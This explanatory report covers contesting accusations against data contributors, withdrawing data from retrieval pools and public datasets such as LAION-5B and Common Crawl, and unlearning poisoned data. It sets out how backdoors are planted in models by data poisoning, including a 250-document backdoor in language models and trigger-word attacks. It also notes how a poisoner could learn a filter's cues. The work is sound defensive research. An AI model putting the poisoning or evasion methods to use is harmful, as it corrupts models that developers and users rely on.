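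A CVE entry is like an accusation against a contributor, except that the accused is the software's supplier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let anyone dispute an entry. They require whoever marks an entry as disputed or rejects it after publication to explain why, and they require programme members to show the tag and explanation wherever they display the entry. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, another body adds the tag if a dispute has merit but the responsible organisation refuses to change the entry. VulDB, a database that issues CVE entries, also publishes the objector's reasoning. A data pool could copy all of this with fairly little effort.

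Under the CVE rules, organisations should also list a flaw if, after a good-faith effort, they can't decide whether it qualifies. This is reasonable because a CVE entry doesn't remove any software. A data pool that automatically deletes everything on a list of suspect data would need the opposite rule, which is to leave undecided cases off the list.

CVE disputes are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by a CVE Board member who works for a security company, counts about 40,500 entries numbered for 2025. As of January 2026, 120 of them were tagged as disputed. Another 85 had been rejected after publication without having been tagged, and 18 had been rejected after being tagged. By these figures, about 13% of the disputed entries for 2025 were rejected, compared with 44% for 2024 and 12% for 2023. The count leaves out disputes that ended when someone corrected the entry and removed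 the tag.

Disputes may be rare because most entries are sound or because people find the process too much trouble, and runZero considers both explanations. A critical report relayed by SecurityBrief US favours the second, saying that many maintainers would rather fix a supposed bug than spend time contesting it. Even well-founded objections can take time to appear on the list. A message quoted in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq* (Johansson, 2025) identifies seven entries about two open-source programs that had been questioned but not tagged as disputed. A small clinic might likewise accept the wrongful deletion of its data because an appeal would be more trouble than the data is worth to it.

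Suppliers can also be authorised to issue CVE entries for their own products, which means they rule on claims against themselves. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a disagreement in which another organisation challenged a supplier's handling of a flaw, appealed to a higher body and eventually published the entry itself. Some disputes are never resolved. *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from another meeting record that some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to show users both views. Showing both views might work in a retrieval pool, where the model can read a warning attached to a document, but a training run has to either include the document or leave it out.

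Journals separate bad data from bad conduct better than the other procedures do. An editor can retract a paper for an honest error, and the paper usually stays online with a notice. After *The Lancet* retracted the paper on vaccines and autism, its co-author John Walker-Smith successfully appealed against a finding of professional misconduct, but the paper remained retracted. A data pool could likewise delete a hospital's mislabelled scans and still clear the hospital of sabotage. The main weakness of retraction is delay. The vaccine paper went unretracted for 12 years, and in that time developers could have trained many models on a data pool that included it.

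The Digital Services Act comes closest to a complete appeals process. Anyone reporting an item should explain why it is illegal, give its location and, in most cases, identify themselves. The service must tell the affected user why it acted and whether it used automated tools. Larger platforms must also accept free complaints for at least six months and may not let software alone decide them. The user can then go to a certified outside body, whose decisions don't bind the platform, or to a court. Platforms must warn, and then suspend, people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices. Published reversal rates don't show how often platforms wrongly remove content, because users appeal only some decisions.

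False accusers can exploit fast removal, as happened in an American case in 2013. A website copied ten posts from Retraction Watch, a blog about withdrawn research, then claimed to be the original publisher and sent a copyright notice. The blog's host took down the genuine posts. A curator can prevent this trick by recording when each item first entered the pool and checking that date before removing anything.

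### Deposits and votes

Some online registries try to discourage false claims by requiring deposits. In a token-curated registry, a design that the software developer Mike Goldin described in 2017, applicants pay a deposit to get an item listed. Anyone can challenge the item by depositing the same amount. Holders of the registry's digital tokens then vote on whether to keep the item, and the losing side forfeits its deposit. A data pool could require similar deposits from contributors and accusers.

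Consider the accuser's deposit first. Let B be what a false accuser gains while the data is in quarantine, D the deposit, and p the chance that the report succeeds anyway. The accuser loses the deposit with probability 1 − p, so a false report is worthwhile if

B > (1 − p)D

If a week without the safety warning is worth $1 million to the drug company and p is 10%, the deposit would have to exceed about $1.1 million to deter it. With a deposit that large, a doctor who is 80% sure that a document is false, and has nothing to gain personally, would expect to lose about $200,000 by reporting it, and so would stay silent. It makes more sense to reduce B by quarantining a document only after the accuser has supplied some evidence.

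Requiring a deposit from each contributor makes fake accounts more expensive. If the deposit is $100, 250 accounts tie up $25,000. But the poisoner gets back the deposit on every account that isn't caught, so a curator who catches 10% of the accounts takes $2,500. An honest clinic can lose its deposit to a false positive, and a volunteer who translates documents into a rare language may be unable to pay one. Owners of websites in Common Crawl never applied to join, so the curator can't collect deposits from them.

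Waiving the deposit for poorer contributors also helps people who create fake accounts, unless somebody verifies identities. A university or medical association could vouch for its members instead. The curator could also limit how much newcomers contribute until their data has passed checks, but this isn't enough by itself, because 250 accounts contributing one document each could still supply the number that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. A group of six hospitals already knows who its members are, so it gains little from deposits.

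Voting is also vulnerable to fake accounts. Suppose a pool with 1,000 honest accounts picks five accounts at random to decide each dispute by majority vote. An attacker who opens 500 fake accounts controls a third of the total and has a majority on about 21% of the juries. With 2,000 fake accounts, the figure is 79%. Weighting votes by tokens or deposits removes the advantage of opening many accounts, but it lets a rich participant buy influence. In March 2025, token holders settled a disputed bet on the prediction market Polymarket by ruling that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. Ukraine hadn't yet signed one, and traders accused a large token holder of swinging the vote.

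Kleros, an online arbitration service, rewards jurors who vote with the majority and penalises those who don't. This encourages jurors to prepare, but also to guess how the others will vote. A juror who alone recognised a rare tumour would lose money for voting correctly. A vote also can't establish a diagnosis the way a biopsy can, and in a private pool most voters can't see the data. The hospitals would do better to choose an independent radiologist before any dispute arises, since members voting on an accusation may compete with the accused.

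### How much evidence should the accused see?

The hospital that puts yellow stickers beside harmless moles could explain the model's mistake at once if it saw which photographs had the highest scores. If it learns only that it failed a test, it can do little except deny wrongdoing. But the curator has good reasons to withhold details. The other hospitals' scores could reveal something about their patients, and a poisoner who learns that the filter flagged the word "lovely" will leave that word out next time.

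The curator can usually show a contributor the items flagged in that contributor's data, because the contributor has already seen them. The reported photograph may belong to somebody else's patient, so the curator should withhold it or ask for consent. Showing the flagged items gives a poisoner some information about the filter. If the curator removes the whole contribution, the poisoner can't use that information to save part of it, but could use it in the next attempt.

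An independent examiner can look at everything else. British courts do something similar in certain national-security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused. After seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the accused without permission. An examiner under the same restriction might never learn why the hospital uses stickers, so the examiner should be free to question the hospital about its own photographs and procedures while keeping the other members' records secret.

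The curator could also commit to the detector's program and threshold before any data arrives, and reveal them only to the examiner. The examiner could then confirm that the curator hadn't adjusted the test to catch a particular contributor, and publish how often the test wrongly flags sound data. The accused could propose experiments without seeing the program. The hospital might ask the examiner to crop out the stickers and run the test again. A much lower score would support the hospital's explanation, but a poisoner who had used stickers as a trigger would get the same result, so the examiner would also want the clinic's records. The examiner has to limit the number of such tests, or a poisoner could use them to find data that passes.

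A junior doctor who reports her own hospital may need anonymity, but anonymity would also protect a drug company that files a false report. The accused doesn't always need to know the reporter's name if the examiner knows it and checks for conflicts of interest.

Secret evidence may be enough to quarantine data for a few days. The data then returns to the pool automatically unless the curator has sent the contributor specific reasons. Deletion or exclusion should require at least one piece of evidence that the contributor can examine and answer, such as a biopsy result for one of its own photographs.

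## How is data withdrawn from a pool that others have already copied?

Suppose a medical journal retracts a clinical trial that recommended 40 milligrams of a drug, after discovering that the safe dose is 4 milligrams. A hospital has the trial in the retrieval pool behind its search assistant and decides to remove it. The hospital can delete the file quickly, but its software has already copied parts of it into several other places. If the trial is also in a public training dataset, thousands of people may have downloaded copies that the dataset's curator can't reach. Withdrawing an item therefore includes telling the pool's users to stop using it, as well as deleting it.

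### One document in a retrieval pool

| Where the trial survives | In what form | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Source folder | The whole file | Delete it, or replace it with a version marked as retracted |
| Text chunks | 12 overlapping passages | Delete or mark all 12 |
| Embeddings | A list of numbers for each passage | Delete them, or recompute them for marked passages |
| Search index | Entries pointing to the embeddings | Remove the entries and rebuild the index |
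| Cached answers | "The usual dose is 40 mg" | Clear the answers that used the trial, or the whole cache |
| Summaries | One line in an overview of 20 trials | Write the overview again without the trial |
| Agents' stored notes | "Dose: 40 mg", with no source | Delete notes from sessions that read the trial |
| Logs and backups | Full copies | Restrict access, set an expiry date, and repeat the removal after any restoration |

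The hospital should first delete the file from the source folder. If it deletes only the chunks, an indexing program that rereads the folder every night will recreate them by morning. Cui and Liu similarly warn that false phrases left inside otherwise sound passages may take effect again when an operator divides or indexes the text differently. The hospital should also add the file's hash to a list that the indexing program checks, in case a colleague uploads the same file again.

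If a file has been split into 12 chunks for retrieval, each chunk needs a label naming the file, or nobody will find them all. Marking a file as retracted takes more care than deleting it, because the retriever can return one chunk without the others. A retraction notice at the top of the file will end up in the first chunk, while a dosage table may be in the eighth, so the notice has to appear in every chunk.

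Text can be recovered from its embedding, even though the embedding looks meaningless. In 2023 Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings, so a leftover embedding could expose part of a patient's record. Many search indexes only hide a deleted entry at first and erase it at the next rebuild. Hiding an entry that lists a wrong dose is enough to protect patients, but a stolen medical file has to be erased.

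The assistant saves, or caches, answers to common questions so that it can reply without searching again. It will keep recommending 40 milligrams until somebody clears the cached answer. Clearing the whole cache takes only some extra computing, so the hospital doesn't need to work out which answers used the trial.

Summaries and notes are harder to find because they may contain the claim without the trial's wording or title. Some assistants run agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps and saves notes for later sessions. A search for the trial's title won't find a note that reads "Dose: 40 mg". The hospital can find that note only if it has recorded which documents the agent read in each session. The agent may also have copied the note into another summary, so the hospital has to keep searching until it finds nothing new.

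To trace an error later, as Cui and Liu propose, an operator has to keep the exact text given to the model, and those records are copies too. The hospital could move the records concerning the trial to a sealed store and delete them when the investigation ends. Removing one file from a compressed backup is often impractical. One solution is to encrypt each contributor's files with a separate key. Destroying that key makes every backup copy of those files unreadable, provided nobody backed up the key.

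### Preparing a dataset for withdrawals

People who hold copies of a public dataset have to do most of the deleting themselves, so they need to know exactly which items to delete. Row numbers don't work because deleting a row renumbers every row after it, so the same number can refer to different items in different copies. Each item needs a stable identifier that the curator never reuses.

Dated versions of the pool let a developer state which version a model was trained on, and a hash for every file lets the developer check that a local copy matches that version. The curator publishes a list of withdrawals with each item's identifier and hash, the date, the reason, the affected versions and any corrected replacement. The curator should sign the list digitally, or someone could circulate a false one to get a rival's data deleted. A training program can download the list before each run and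 skip everything on it.

Researchers need old versions of a pool to repeat earlier experiments, but those versions still contain the bad data. A curator can keep an old version's description and hashes public while restricting access to the data itself, or removing the data if it is unlawful.

A list of withdrawals helps only people who check it. If people have to register before downloading a dataset, the curator can write to them about a withdrawal, but the message won't reach anyone who got a copy from a colleague.

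### Copies that have changed

Any edit changes a file's hash, so a copy of a trial report with one comma removed won't match a list of withdrawn files' hashes. Near-duplicate matching can still find the copy.

For text, the software breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and computes the Jaccard similarity

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the two sets of runs. The numerator counts the runs that both documents contain, and the denominator counts the runs that at least one contains. A 300-word text has 296 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the original and the edited copy share 291 of 301 runs, and J is 0.97.

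Comparing every pair of documents in a web corpus would take far too long, so curators often use MinHash. The program applies a hash function to every run in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Two documents have the same smallest result with probability J. With 100 different hash functions, each document gets 100 numbers, which the program divides into 20 groups of five. It compares two documents in full only if they agree on all five numbers in at least one group, which happens with probability

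1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

This is practically certain for the edited copy and about 0.6% likely for two texts with a similarity of 0.2. At four bytes per number, storing 100 numbers for each of three billion pages takes 1.2 terabytes, which is manageable.

The larger problem is mistaken deletions. If a fact-checker quotes a false 300-word article in full and adds 300 words of rebuttal, the similarity is about 0.5, and the program will flag the rebuttal as a candidate match 47% of the time. The official copy of a retracted paper, with the notice attached, is an even closer match to the original, but a curator would want to keep it. Someone therefore has to review matches or set rules for them. Near-duplicate matching also misses translations and thorough paraphrases.

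A perceptual hash records a picture's rough pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gets nearly the same value. Unrelated pictures occasionally get similar values too. If one picture in a million falsely matched an entry on a list, a dataset of 5.8 billion pictures would produce 5,800 false matches.

### LAION-5B

The best-documented withdrawal is of LAION-5B, the index of captioned images described earlier. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. According to 404 Media, the researchers combined perceptual and exact hashes with analysis of the images. LAION, the German non-profit that published the dataset, withdrew it on 19 December.

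Withdrawing LAION's index did not delete the pictures that users had already downloaded. LAION (2024) says it posted a notice on its website urging users to delete the dataset or remove the suspected material themselves. It also complains that it heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before Stanford published them, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Publicity can send people looking for illegal images before the curator has removed the links. Software researchers commonly avoid this by warning the supplier privately and setting a publication date so that the supplier can't ignore the warning.

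The clean-up took eight months. LAION obtained lists of hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and David Thiel, who had written the Stanford report. It compared them with hashes of its own images, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. LAION had the hashes of its own images only because it had computed them in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning, in response to Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains.

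LAION removed 2,236 links that matched lists from three partners. The lists produced 2,861 matches in total, presumably because some links matched more than one list. On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links and captions, and asked everyone still using the old version to switch.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected material known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. But it searched for exact hash matches, which miss altered copies. Only 1,714 entries matched the 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied, and LAION doesn't explain the gap. The old dataset may therefore have contained more abuse images than LAION counted. LAION also used automatic filters to remove tens of millions of other links, which may have included some of the rest.

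### When the list itself is dangerous

If LAION had published the 2,236 links so that others could delete them, the list would also have been a directory of abuse images. A public list of stolen medical files would likewise direct people to those files.

Hashes reduce the danger because they let people check files they already have, and nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. They protect web addresses less well, because anyone with an old copy of the dataset can hash every address in it and see which ones match the published hashes of withdrawn addresses. Child-protection organisations usually give their lists only to vetted partners. Another option is a keyed hash, which can't be computed without a secret key. The curator keeps the key and checks individual items for users, with a limit on how many each user can submit. Unless the curator adds further cryptography, these checks let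 the curator learn what users hold.

LAION hid the illegal links by removing many others with them. Users compare an old copy with Re-LAION-5B and delete every link missing from the new version. The less strict of its two releases omits about 65 million links, of which only about one in 29,000 is among the 2,236 illegal ones. Users lose about 1.1% of the dataset, most of it presumably lawful. The illegal links stay hidden only if they are hard to tell apart from the others removed, and LAION gives no measurement of that. LAION also requires registration for both releases, which should make it easier to send users later notices.

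### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Earlier withdrawals did little to stop researchers from using the data. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance video from its campus. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third, which was a collection of faces. The withdrawn data was still widely available, partly because other researchers had built new datasets from it, and papers continued to use it. Peng and colleagues attribute the continued use partly to unclear withdrawal notices. A researcher who finds a dead link can't tell whether the dataset has moved or whether using it is now considered wrong.

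A withdrawal can reach further if somebody pursues the copies. In August 2024 the Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN announced that a large Dutch-language training dataset had gone offline. *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset* (Sterling, 2024) reports that the person offering it had accepted a cease-and-desist order. According to BREIN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the foundation also had GEITje-7B, a language model trained on that dataset, taken offline in January 2025.

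Thiel made the same demand after the release of Re-LAION-5B. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes his call to withdraw "tainted models" that can still produce abuse images. An older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had singled out, remained easy to obtain until Runway ML removed it that same week. Taking a model offline, like withdrawing a dataset, leaves existing copies with the people who downloaded them. Changing the model so that it no longer reflects the data is a separate problem.

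### Hidden but not deleted

Common Crawl's archive is much harder to clean because many other corpora come from it. *The New York Times* asked the organisation in July 2023 to remove its articles, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, did the same in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Alliance that about 50% of its members' content was gone.

On 4 November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archive still contained large quantities of articles from both. According to PPC Land's summary of his investigation, none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. The tool gave similarly wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one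 publisher had used it and concluded that its articles were gone.

Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*. He denies lying to publishers and says that editing the archive's files after publication would break their integrity. Instead, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public tools. Skrenta adds that a "no captures" result reflects how the index works and doesn't show what the archive stores.

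Both accounts agree that the old files still contain the articles, but differ over whether Common Crawl made this clear to publishers. Hiding a page from the index does little to prevent AI training on it, because developers can download whole archive files without using the search tool. Common Crawl could write new files without the withdrawn pages and destroy the old ones, but this would be expensive for an archive of many petabytes, and any references to positions in the old files would need updating. It still wouldn't affect FineWeb or the dozens of other corpora that developers have already derived from the archive.

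On 4 November, BREIN announced that Common Crawl had complied with its request concerning two million Dutch news articles. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* describes the articles as removed, but BREIN's annual report says only that Common Crawl made them "inaccessible". A contributor who receives a confirmation should therefore ask whether the data has been deleted from the stored files, will be left out of future editions or is only missing from the search results.

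Common Crawl leaves its old files unchanged, so its most useful tool may be a list for the developers who use them. In September 2025 it published a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received, because many users didn't know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). It has since marked that announcement as obsolete, but Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says work on the registry continues. Developers could choose to use the registry to filter old downloads.

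A registry of websites can't be used to find copies of a work on other people's sites. In July 2026, three publishers, the novelist Scott Turow, and his company sued Google over the training of its Gemini models. Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* reports the allegation that some of the disputed works reached Common Crawl from pirate sites, where a publisher's own instructions to crawlers have no effect. Finding those copies would require matching the text itself. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared.

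Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the trade body Digital Content Next sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding the removal of its members' articles from existing datasets. Digital Content Next alleges that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying, then later said it couldn't because of the cost of solving technical problems. These disputes concern copyright, but poisoned data would pose the same practical problem. If Common Crawl used this procedure for the pages of deliberate errors that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in its archive, the pages would disappear from searches but stay in the files.

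### Retracted papers

Unlike most web pages, nearly all recent scientific papers have a permanent identifier and can be checked against the Retraction Watch Database, which lists well over 50,000 retractions. AI systems still repeat retracted findings because many never make this check.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three openly available models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. He chose high-profile papers retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Without web access, the models recognised only 12% to 18% of them as retracted. They often answered that the text contained no sign of a retraction, which suggests they relied on the abstract rather than anything they had learned about the paper. When given full articles from a comparison set of sound papers, they wrongly reported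 a retraction in only 0.11% of usable answers.

The comparison set accidentally included three retracted papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. Three papers are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast supports putting the retraction notice in the text the model reads.

Models also use retracted work when nobody asks about its status. In *Learned Publishing*, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers 30 times each. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* reports that none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. *AI misuse of retracted literature* put 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers to three chatbots. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers,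 Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek one. DeepSeek's low figure doesn't show that it recognised the retractions, since ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question. The companies have since replaced these models, but newer ones will make the same mistake if they aren't given a paper's status.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots checked a list of 132 publications. They identified retracted papers unreliably and gave different results when asked again. It is far simpler for ordinary software to look up each paper's identifier in a retraction database and attach the paper's status before the model reads the text. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that a system can't give less weight to retracted evidence if its context doesn't include the retraction, and proposes evaluating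 research systems on whether they take retractions into account.

### What guidance and law require

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued an information sheet called *AI Data Security*. ExecutiveGov summarises its advice against data poisoning as verifying where data comes from during collection and checking its quality. The sheet also recommends hashes to detect changes, digital signatures on revised data, and a signed log of changes in which old entries cannot be altered. A curator who followed this advice would have most of what a withdrawal list requires. However, the advice is voluntary, and the sheet's section on deletion covers erasing an organisation's own drives, not copies held by others.

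Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will be binding only for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of medical devices. It requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe hashes, dated versions or withdrawal lists. Article 10 requires providers to manage information about the origin of their data, and Article 11 requires technical documentation. A company that doesn't know which edition of a dataset it used would find it hard to show that it had responded to poison in that edition. These duties fall on the provider of the AI system, so a volunteer who curates a public dataset doesn't have to warn anyone under Article 15.

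The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Under Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that erases someone's personal data at that person's request must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A curator who kept no record of who downloaded the dataset can argue that notifying them is impossible.

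## Can a trained model be rid of data that has been withdrawn?

Deleting a photograph from a pool doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. The surest way to remove the photograph's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. But this takes about as much time and computation as the original training, which can last months for a large language model. Unlearning is meant to take less of both. The developer alters the existing model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the withdrawn data.

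Retraining also fails if the developer hasn't found enough of the poisoned documents. Suppose an attacker planted 1,000 in a corpus and the developer has identified 700 of them. The developer could pay to retrain the model and still get the same fault, because 300 poisoned documents would remain and 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### Retraining one shard at a time

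SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a method that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the computation needed for retraining if the developer prepares for it. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, the developer trains a separate model on each part of the data (a shard) and combines their predictions by vote. When someone withdraws a sample, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Within a shard, the training program adds the data slice by slice and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the copy saved before the slice that contained the withdrawn sample.

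The saving depends on how the developer assigns data to shards. Take 20 shards of equal size and a contributor who withdraws 100 samples. If the developer spread the samples at random, the expected number of affected shards is

20 × [1 − (19/20)¹⁰⁰] ≈ 19.9

so nearly every model needs retraining. If the developer put all the contributor's samples in one shard, only one model does, which is about 5% of the work.

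Grouping also means that removing everything a suspect contributor supplied takes little retraining, unless the attacker has spread the poison over several accounts. Some contributors supply too much data for one shard. The centre with more than half of the skin images in Malkani's study would fill more than ten of the 20 shards. If all the children's scans come from one hospital and go into one shard, 19 of the 20 models are trained without any and can outvote the one trained on them.

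*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, including SISA with five shards, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When 1,000 randomly chosen images of one class were withdrawn, SISA took 96.5% as long as full retraining. That isn't surprising, since 1,000 scattered images are practically certain to include some from all five shards. According to a rule *MUBox* cites from the original SISA paper, five shards save time only for fewer than 15 deletion requests. Sharding also lowered the classifier's accuracy before any images were withdrawn, from 93.2% for a single model trained on all the images to 83.8%.

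With a large language model, the developer would also have to run every shard's model for each answer. Sharding is easier to justify for a small classifier, such as one a hospital group trains on its scans.

### When the list of bad data is incomplete

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave a name to the problem of repairing a model when the developer has found only some of the bad data. They describe how much the developer has found by

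α = |S_f| / |S_m|

where S_m is the set of all manipulated samples and S_f the part that the developer has identified. If the developer has found 100 of 500 poisoned images, α is 0.2. Methods designed for privacy requests assume that the list is complete, and most try to imitate a model retrained without the listed data. If α is below 1, that model may still be poisoned, so imitating it is the wrong goal. Goel and colleagues instead measure accuracy on the inputs that the manipulation affects, such as pictures with the trigger, and separately on all other inputs.

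They tested two kinds of bad data. To create a backdoor, they put a small white patch on some training images and gave them all the same label. To imitate systematic labelling errors, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They manipulated 1% of the training images in most tests and 10% in the cat-and-dog test. Each unlearning method then received between 10% and 100% of the manipulated images.

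Retraining without the identified images had no effect on the backdoor when the developer had found less than 80% of the poisoned images. With the swapped labels, retraining helped more as α rose. The results probably differ because each mislabelled cat adds a little to the confusion, whereas a simple backdoor works almost fully once the model has seen enough examples.

The 80% figure comes from simple manipulations of a few image datasets, but it is now cited as a general threshold. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) states that existing methods degrade rapidly when the share found drops below 80%. This is a useful warning, but if the number of poisoned samples left in the data is what matters, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest for language models, the necessary share depends on how many there were at the start. To leave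 fewer than 250, a developer has to find more than half of 500 poisoned documents but more than 97.5% of 10,000.

### Weakening the parameters behind a backdoor

One method in Goel and colleagues' tests removed the backdoor even when α was only 0.1. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) looks for parameters that matter much more to the identified bad samples than to the training data as a whole. For each parameter θᵢ, it computes an importance Fᵢ for the bad samples and Dᵢ for the training set, both from the squared gradients of the loss. If Fᵢ is more than t times Dᵢ, where t is a threshold, the software shrinks the parameter:

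θᵢ becomes θᵢ × min(λDᵢ/Fᵢ, 1)

Here λ controls how strongly a parameter shrinks. Suppose a parameter has an importance of 0.4 for the bad samples and 0.001 for the training set, with t = 50 and λ = 1. The ratio is 400, which is above t, so the software multiplies the parameter by 1/400, reducing it almost to zero.

SSD doesn't train on the remaining data, so the undiscovered poison can't reintroduce the backdoor. But the method suits only faults that depend on a few parameters. In the backdoored model, Goel and colleagues found parameters with importance ratios of around 800. In the model trained on swapped labels, no ratio reached 200, and SSD didn't help at all. SSD also reduced the backdoored models' accuracy on ordinary images, by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

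Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, reduced this damage with two changes. First, they chose a measure of importance that produces fewer extreme values. They suspected that SSD sometimes underestimates a parameter's importance to the training set so badly that the ratio becomes huge and the software shrinks a parameter the model needs. Second, they changed how the software searches for the right threshold. It starts with a mild intervention and strengthens it until the model gives the attacker's labels to far fewer of the identified poisoned images. By default it stops when the model's accuracy on those labels has fallen to 20% of its original value. Reducing it to zero would damage the model, because some poisoned images already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so their labels are correct.

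They repeated Goel and colleagues' backdoor tests with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images and values of α from 0.1 to 1. They measured how often the model gave triggered test images their true labels, relative to a model retrained without any poison:

| Method | Poison healed | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 18.24% | – |
| Retraining without the identified images | 40.68% | none |
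| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41% |

With only one poisoned image identified, Potion healed 68% on average. It took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. These are good results for visible patches, but the search for a threshold relies on the poisoned images having wrong labels, so it should work poorly on clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

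Newatia and colleagues' method, RELOAD, also changes selected parameters, but then fine-tunes the model on the remaining data. They report that it corrected a backdoor from 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images when the developer had found only ten. That result deserves an independent test, because the other 90 poisoned images are still in the fine-tuning data.

### When the list contains sound data

A list can also include clean data by mistake, and even Δ-Influence mostly flagged clean images. Li and colleagues, who developed that tracing method, also compared unlearning methods and found that SSD makes the model much less accurate if the list contains many clean images. So does SCRUB, which trains the model to change its answers on the listed data and keep them the same on everything else. Full retraining and fine-tuning on the remaining data were much less affected by wrongly listed images.

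In the MUBox tests, using SSD to remove 1,000 ordinary images drawn from all ten CIFAR-10 classes reduced the model's accuracy from 93.2% to 50.1%. The researchers used the settings from SSD's original paper, so careful tuning might have prevented some of the loss.

The two approaches therefore need different lists. Retraining needs a list that includes nearly all the poisoned images, but including a fair number of clean ones does little harm. SSD and probably Potion need a list with very few clean images, but it can be short. A developer with thousands of suspect images could have people check the most suspicious ones, run Potion on those confirmed as poisoned, and keep the full list for retraining.

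### When the developer knows all the poison

Even a complete list doesn't guarantee that unlearning will work. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each one every poisoned sample and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They ran the tests on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on the 355-million-parameter language model GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge 25,000 film reviews. The attacks included Witches' Brew on the images, a trigger word in the reviews, and poison that lowers an image classifier's overall accuracy.

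The table shows the classifier's accuracy after the last of these attacks. A model retrained without the poison reached 89.24%.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
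| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Training the model to fail on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |

No method removed every kind of poison. Further training on clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it generally failed against Witches' Brew and the trigger word, even where the model's ordinary accuracy stayed high. The last three treatments left the model worse than before, and the final one reduced its accuracy to chance. Training the image classifier to fail on the poison weakened Witches' Brew, but the same treatment brought no similar improvement in GPT-2.

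The researchers also tested whether the models kept any trace of the data. They added faint random noise ξ to some training samples and later computed

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

for each one, where ε is the strength of the noise and g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original sample without the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, I averages zero. After training on the noisy samples, the average is above zero. None of the eight methods completely removed this trace from both models. Most of them nevertheless did well on a standard membership inference test, so an auditor who used only that test could wrongly conclude that the data was gone.

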